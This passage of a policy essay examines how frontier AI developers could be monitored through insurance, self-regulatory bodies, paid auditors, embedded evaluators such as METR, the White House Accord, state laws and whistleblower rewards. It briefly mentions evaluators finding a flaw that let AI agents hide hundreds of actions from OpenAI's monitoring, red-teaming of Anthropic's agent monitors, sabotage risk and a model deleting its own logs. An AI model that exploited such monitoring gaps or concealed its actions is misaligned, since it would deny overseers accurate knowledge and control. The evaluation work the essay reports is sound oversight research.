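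Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to make their customers safer. According to CSIS's account of their study, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, required few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

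An insurer can profit without reducing risk, for example by collecting $100 million in premiums when it expects to pay $80 million in claims. Improving its customers' security would save the insurer money on claims, but it would have to pay for inspections now, and customers could switch next year to a cheaper rival, which would then benefit from the improvements. Trout also reports that some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

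CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they lacked common standards, shared data on incidents and a way to look inside their customers' systems. It wants governments to supply these for AI, and Schwarcz and Wolff similarly recommend compulsory collection of incident data. Better data would probably help with ordinary losses, but nobody can collect data on catastrophes that have not happened, and insurers would still have a reason to ignore losses above the policy limit.

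Insurance can even discourage a company from recording its problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could help enforce the companies' voluntary safety accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that nobody reported it.

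### Compulsory cover with the state as last resort

Developers will not buy enough insurance voluntarily and insurers will not sell it, so several people want the law to require it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like the insurance nuclear plant operators must carry.

Trout proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one mutual insurer that they own together. With only one insurer, no developer could shop around for an easier inspection. The members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others monitored. He would not let a company meet the requirement solely through a captive insurer, one that the company itself owns, because the company would then be monitoring itself.

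Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the study. He supports using insurance as regulation but concedes that a mutual owned by the developers is unlikely to arise without a law. Such a mutual would also be inspecting its own owners, and one with five members would find it harder to discipline a member than one with fifty would.

The state would cover losses beyond what the private layers could pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, points out that governments already carry this risk, because they cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. A formal scheme would let the government demand something in return, such as a fee or inspections. But a public agency would struggle to set a fair price, because developers would know far more about their systems than the agency would.

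CSIS supports a federal backstop but doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. There are around a hundred reactors in known places, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a good objection to covering every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to covering only developers, because a regulator could easily list the few that exist.

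The more of a loss AI companies have to cover, the more they gain from monitoring. If they had to cover $13.5 billion between them, as the nuclear industry and its insurers do, halving the annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save them $67.5 million a year. That would pay for a serious inspectorate, but it is little more than 1 per cent of what society would gain. Compulsory insurance would therefore make more monitoring worthwhile for the companies, but it would not fully align their interests with the public's.

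### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, but it is much weaker than INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes safety practices and helped create a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time.

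The Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and it cannot delay a release. Its members do not have to pay for one another's accidents. They share a reputation, but they compete for the same customers, so a safety failure at one may bring business to another.

Such an agreement should help with events like the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic searched its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. A private warning in May might have led it to look two months earlier, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

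### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

A stronger proposal would be to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes rules for an industry and enforces them on its members. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. FINRA inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

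A contributor to Lawfare, an online legal publication, proposed the idea for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body with federal oversight in which independent technical experts would review models. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. It was unclear what tests the administration wanted or who would pay, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

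According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Google's version would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that accredited evaluators could also monitor models after release and audit companies' risk management. Pre-release tests alone would miss models that companies use only internally.

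Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation argue that industry fees would pay for experts whom a government salary could not attract. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* responds to the worry about capture by pointing out that technology companies already have great influence through private lobbying. It argues that a self-regulatory organisation would replace this lobbying with a formal public process. This is optimistic, since the companies could still lobby privately as well.

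FINRA's record is mixed. Its own review in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 that certificates sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that they had authority over the certificates, and the multibillion-dollar fraud continued until 2009. An AI body that could examine only models intended for release might similarly fail to act on warnings about other models.

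The FINRA model also depends on government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because private bodies may not use such power without supervision. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Its authority concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI equivalent could compel anyone to join. Without such a law, rivals that agreed to hold back an AI model might also face antitrust claims.

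For now the AI companies have only a voluntary accord, which six of them signed with Trump in September. It encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects officials to let them form a self-regulatory organisation. He warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He would add government laboratories, public-interest groups and AI users such as banks and hospitals to the organisation, and let them complain to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

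FINRA has thousands of members, so it depends little on any single firm. Among the six signatories, Google owns part of Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to its fellow members. The deadlines they agreed with officials in December are modest. According to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they promised a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that an independent committee to oversee the teams running the controls is also due to meet by the end of January.

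### Whom private monitors answer to

An insurer's managers owe their duties to its shareholders, or to its members if it is a mutual. If a precaution would save ten thousand lives but not reduce claims, the managers have no financial reason to demand it. American state regulators check that insurers can pay their claims and treat customers fairly, but generally do not tell them which dangers to look for. CSIS acknowledges that leaving public safety standards to people with no democratic mandate is uncomfortable. It argues that private insurers can act faster than legislators, which is true, but speed is of little use if they act on the wrong incentive.

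Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Insurers and industry inspectors such as INPO usually learn a company's secrets by promising to keep them. An insurer that finds a serious danger can ask for changes, raise the premium or cancel the policy. Cancelling protects the insurer, but the company may continue without insurance, and then nobody outside it is watching. This could realistically happen in AI, since Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Being refused insurance would not necessarily stop a developer of that size. It would be more likely to stop a small business that wanted to use the developer's model.

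Boiler law offers a partial remedy. Many American states require an insurer to tell the state's chief inspector when it cancels or refuses cover because a boiler is unsafe. A similar duty for AI insurers would cost very little and help a regulator decide which developer to visit. Some developers might then go without insurance for fear of being reported, unless the law also required them to have it.

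## Auditors and evaluators paid by the companies they check

An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks a company's claims and practices and reports on them. Unlike an insurer, which loses money if its inspector misses a serious fault, an auditor usually collects its fee whether or not its report is right. If the company chooses the auditor, as in most audits, the auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they know of no market in which the inspected party does not hire its own auditor. The leading AI companies have now agreed to outside audits, so it matters how much this arrangement distorts the findings.

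### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the rating, although investors rely on it. In the years before the financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities could take them to another agency if the first seemed likely to be strict. The commission that investigated the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given the top rating that year.

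An honest agency might also have failed to foresee that house prices would fall across the whole country. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point more directly to bias. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The other found that an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the borrower-paid agency had more business to lose.

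In 2010 the US Senate voted to let a public board assign credit rating agencies to new securities, so that banks could no longer choose who rated them. The final law made the plan depend on a further study, and regulators never adopted the plan.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and a factory that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity. But factories often paid less for a report than the sampling alone would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took the samples.

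The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
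- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit and without warning.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers had the same engineers re-measure pollution at some factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Many of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

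| | Factory hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them than at those that had. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of better auditors volunteering for the new system.

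About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories with assigned auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the pollution board punished offenders, since honest audits changed behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. Factories at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, while those slightly above it seldom did.

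The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade if the engineers who did the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

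Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The pollution board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the court that had imposed the original system did not consent until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. As of 2019, officials checked the auditors' paperwork but still did not re-measure pollution on site, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. This omission is serious because an auditor who expects no re-check can still take a bribe from a factory that had no say in choosing him. Two other Indian states examined the reform but made no changes.

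### What it cannot show about rare catastrophes

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors lie less when the client neither chooses nor pays them and somebody checks their work. But the re-checks worked because a second team could measure pollution from the same chimney ten days later, whereas nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe next year.

Suppose a strict auditor approves only companies whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 1,000, while a lenient one allows up to one in 100, and each has approved five companies a year for four years. If every company was right at its auditor's limit, the strict auditor has a 98 per cent chance of a spotless record and the lenient one an 82 per cent chance. A regulator that sees two spotless records can hardly tell which auditor is ten times as lax, and waiting for a failure to find out would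 mean waiting for a catastrophe.

An honest auditor can also be wrong, and making auditors independent does not fix a bad test. The scientists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion were not trying to please a client. In Gujarat everybody agreed on what to measure and how, whereas AI evaluators are still working out which tests predict dangerous behaviour.

Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can examine the most capable AI models. A new auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex cases like this. They think auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough.

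A regulator could re-check parts of an AI audit by having another team repeat a sample of the tests, or read some of the same transcripts and see whether it reached the same conclusions. The regulator could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and then sees whether the inspector reports it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. An auditor whose fee depended on finding planted faults would have a reason to look hard, though this would test only its ability to find the kinds of fault somebody had thought to plant.

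### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In AI, an outside body that mainly tests models is often called an evaluator. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, depends on donations and takes nothing from developers for its evaluations except free use of their models. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits early on, but it had no formal agreements of the kind it wanted.

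By early 2026, METR had access to much more information. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published a review of both Anthropic's argument and the passages missing from the public version. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

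A separate Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, relied on internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw some of this unpublished evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

METR is unusually open about the compromises it makes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a trial with several developers, METR says that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this affected the trial's design. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit" and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. The public report omits some supporting details without marking the omissions. Companies saw the draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

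Letting companies withdraw silently makes it easier to persuade them to take part, which may have been necessary in a first trial. It also makes the published results less informative, because a company that dislikes what the evaluators are finding can leave without readers learning why. The same problem would arise if Gujarat's dirtiest factories could withdraw from the audit and keep their names out of the records.

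The terms at OpenAI that summer were stricter. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and the computers they used could not leave the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

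A factory in Gujarat could withhold next year's fee. An AI developer can withhold next year's access, and no other source can replace it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised in September 2026 to solve this by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Such "embedded" evaluators could watch a model being trained, talk to staff and examine decisions that a test of the finished model would not reveal.

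Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, broadly similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

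These terms are exceptional even at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them.

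Anthropic had first named Accenture, a large consulting company, as an embedded evaluator, and will pay it directly for this work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this job. The standard example of the danger is the energy company Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and both firms collapsed. Accenture may do honest work, but an unwelcome report could lose it other business with Anthropic as well as its evaluation fee.

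OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
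- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. It had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

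In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full.

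OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, since METR now works inside both OpenAI and its closest rival and could accidentally carry valuable methods from one to the other. But Anthropic faces the same risk and has dealt with it by listing what METR must keep secret, which leaves everything else open. This is better than deciding in advance which questions the evaluator may ask, because the most important question may arise only after the evaluation has begun.

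Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues only partly accept the comparison. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, and a supervisor who is ignored can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Embedded evaluators have no such powers. The paper proposes that all the developers contribute to a pooled fund managed by an independent body. This is similar to Gujarat's central pool. The fund would end the evaluators' financial dependence on the developers they check, but only a contract or a law could stop a developer from ending their access.

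### Grades of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe either METR's six employees at Anthropic or a reviewer who read a company's summary for an afternoon. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits. At the first, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and must take a good deal on trust. Higher levels give the auditor more access, extend the audit to the whole company and require less trust. At the fourth, verification is continuous and would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor, so rival countries could rely on it in a treaty.

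The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. These recommendations are modest, but labels like these would let a customer, an insurer or a legislator ask for a specific depth of audit, and would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one.

A high level of assurance would not remove the conflict of interest. A company might give its auditor every document and still dismiss it for reaching a conclusion the company dislikes. The level of assurance would need to appear beside a statement of who chose the auditor and who paid it.

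### The White House Accord and the state laws

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent "auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, which also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

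Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that, for now, the Accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and creates no process for certifying auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will write the standards themselves, so an auditor may measure its client against rules the client helped draft.

Under the dates set on 3 December, the companies will hire external auditors by the end of that month but only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. On this schedule, some committees may first meet a month after the auditor has started, and managers would probably have chosen the auditor who checks their own work. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required a committee of independent directors to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor of a listed company's accounts.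 The AI companies could adopt the same rule without waiting for Congress.

OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. A six-week or four-month project can reveal a great deal, but under the Accord nobody outside the company can require another one.

Some states are making audits compulsory. Illinois will require developers of the most capable models to undergo safety audits every year from 2028. The Accord lets companies decline to be examined, but the Illinois law will not. However, about 30 per cent of the factories in the Gujarat experiment submitted no audit in a given year although the law required one, and the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely not to submit. Illinois will therefore have to pursue missing reports as well as bad ones. If developers can freely choose and replace their auditors, compulsory audits will also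 bring lenient auditors more business.

California has concentrated on the auditors. In autumn 2026 it adopted laws that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, set out the main ideas. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out an AI audit required by state law. The agency would publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. This would help to exclude frauds, but companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

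Under the original form of SB 813, the state's Attorney General would license private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer could use a model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. Complete protection would be worth up to $100 million a year to a company with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit. Such a company would be willing to pay a few million dollars for a certificate, and more to the certifier most likely to grant one.

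| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who hears the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | The pollution board, by withdrawing the licence | The pollution board and the factory |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR's donors | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | Anthropic and the public, with limited redactions |
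| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | An independent board committee |
| AB 1405, as introduced | The company, from enrolled auditors | The company | The company | The company; the state hears complaints about auditors |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from licensed certifiers | The developer | The developer, by switching; the Attorney General, by revoking the licence | The developer; the Attorney General and legislature receive yearly reports |

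Under the Accord, a company can receive an alarming report without any outsider learning of it. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require evaluators to report, but such reporting would need a public authority able to respond.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 began as a version of a broader idea, the "regulatory market", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in 2019. Under this scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the UN's AI panel lists regulatory markets among its options.

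Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of making AI safe. They could also change their tests the same week a new kind of failure appeared, as long as they still met the government's target.

The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. This happened in Gujarat, where the state licensed the auditors and the factories bought the reports they wanted. In Europe, governments also license private certifiers of medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly approved its quality controls. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland says it was a victim of the fraud, which French government inspectors uncovered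 in 2010. The European Union now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits.

Supporters reply that a regulator would not risk being lenient if it could lose its licence. That is a good answer where harm is frequent enough to count. If one regulator's clients cause 40 injuries a year and another's cause 10, the government can see which is failing. But with catastrophes there may be nothing to count until it is too late, so a lax regulator could win most of the market before anyone had evidence against it.

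The government could keep some of the benefits of competition by assigning developers to regulators itself, at a fixed fee. Regulators would then compete for licences by showing how many planted faults they could find, instead of for clients by being agreeable. But with only a handful of developers, the market might support two or three regulators at most. Withdrawing one licence could leave several developers with no competent regulator, and a regulator that knew this would have less reason to fear losing its licence.

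## Informants, prediction markets and volunteer monitors

An auditor can examine only what a company shows it, but the company's employees may see what the auditor is not shown. Warnings can also come from traders betting on whether a disaster will happen, or from a doctor who notices reports of strange pneumonia cases abroad. None of these people needs a licence or a right of entry. Somebody still has to check their warnings and act on them, and few existing arrangements require anyone to do so.

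### Paying people to report fraud

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known system of rewards for whistleblowers, people, usually insiders, who report wrongdoing. A whistleblower must provide original information before the authorities ask for it. If it leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. The money comes from a fund that offenders pay for, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). People who took part in the fraud can still collect a reduced award, which is sensible because they often know the most. The SEC also pays less to those who wait too long to report, and it cut eight awards for delay in 2025.

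In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak 2026) reports that the following year the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. That is about one award for every 400 tips. Cases take years, so this isn't a true success rate, but it indicates how much sorting the staff must do. Whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now producing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis 2026).

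Rewards also depend on how willing the regulator is to punish. The SEC brought 348 cases in the 2026 financial year, 24 per cent fewer than the year before, and the money it obtained fell from $17.9 billion to $1.1 billion, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). If that continues, future whistleblowers will share a much smaller sum.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the frauds, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties. In health care, where an older law gives informants a share of what the government recovers,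 employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but this is reasonable evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The study covers only frauds that were exposed, and they date from 1996 to 2004, before the SEC's whistleblower programme existed.

Paying informants a share of fines suits fraud better than catastrophic risks, because a tip that prevents a disaster may leave no loss to recover and only a small fine to share. In California, a developer that fails to report a dangerous incident can owe at most $1 million. If the state copied the SEC's terms, the informant would receive nothing, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Even without that threshold, the informant would receive at most $300,000.

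### What protects an AI employee

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

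California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the informant monthly updates.

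However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer on another team who noticed a model deleting its own logs would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal acts, and a contractor might have no protection at all. Reporting anonymously would give the engineer limited protection, because her manager would have a short list of suspects if only six people knew about the logs.

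Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to her dismissal. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this applies only to reports the law covers, which probably don't include objections to an ordinary product launch.

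A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It would not offer them a reward. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

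Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through her office's website. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws she could enforce in response, including existing rules on data security and hacking. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

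### Extinction bounties

A more radical proposal would make informing on a dangerous project extremely profitable. The website Extinction Bounties suggests huge fines for activities that threaten human survival, such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to develop a superbug. Anyone in the world whose evidence led to a conviction would receive the fine. People who might be accused would buy insurance, and their insurers would watch them closely to avoid having to pay. The site adapts "fine-insured bounties", the economist Robin Hanson's general scheme for enforcing criminal law.

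The scheme relies on large projects needing many people. If each of 50 employees has an independent 2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the individual chance is 10 per cent, the project is almost certain to be exposed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, argues that a sensible engineer would not join such a project, because every additional colleague is another person who might turn everyone in.

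*Extinction Bounties* claims that bounty hunters would push detection close to 100 per cent and would try to minimise false accusations, because these use up resources and earn nothing. But false accusations earn nothing only if courts never convict the innocent. Suppose a bounty is $10 million, a false case costs $20,000 to prepare, and one false case in 100 succeeds. Each false accusation then brings in $100,000 on average. A deposit of about $81,000, payable to the accused if the case failed, would remove the expected profit, but it would also deter a junior employee whose evidence was honest and incomplete.

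Rewards for informants can encourage false accusations. From 1692, English law provided a £40 reward for the conviction of a highway robber. In 1754, a constable exposed a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel that had staged robberies and framed men for them to claim the reward. One of the framed men, Joshua Kidden, had already been hanged.

A vague law would increase the danger, and Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* suggests leaving the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy". Under this proposal, existing models would generally be allowed, but training a more powerful one would probably bring a fine. Researchers would have to guess where the line was, and their colleagues could profit if they guessed wrong.

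The site presents this suspicion as an advantage, describing under the heading "No One to Trust" a laboratory where a co-worker, an intern or the boss might secretly be gathering evidence. Such suspicion would make conspiracies harder, but it would also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, which is the most useful kind of safety reporting. Pilots admit their mistakes to NASA because they risk little by doing so. An engineer who told a colleague that an experiment had gone further than planned would be giving him evidence worth a lot of money, so she would probably say nothing and write nothing down.

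It is also doubtful that bounty hunters could collect the full fine, since they can get only what the offender or the insurer has. The Extinction Bounties site suggests that even a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient, but no insurer could cover that much. For offenders who cannot pay, the site's *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes ordinary jail.

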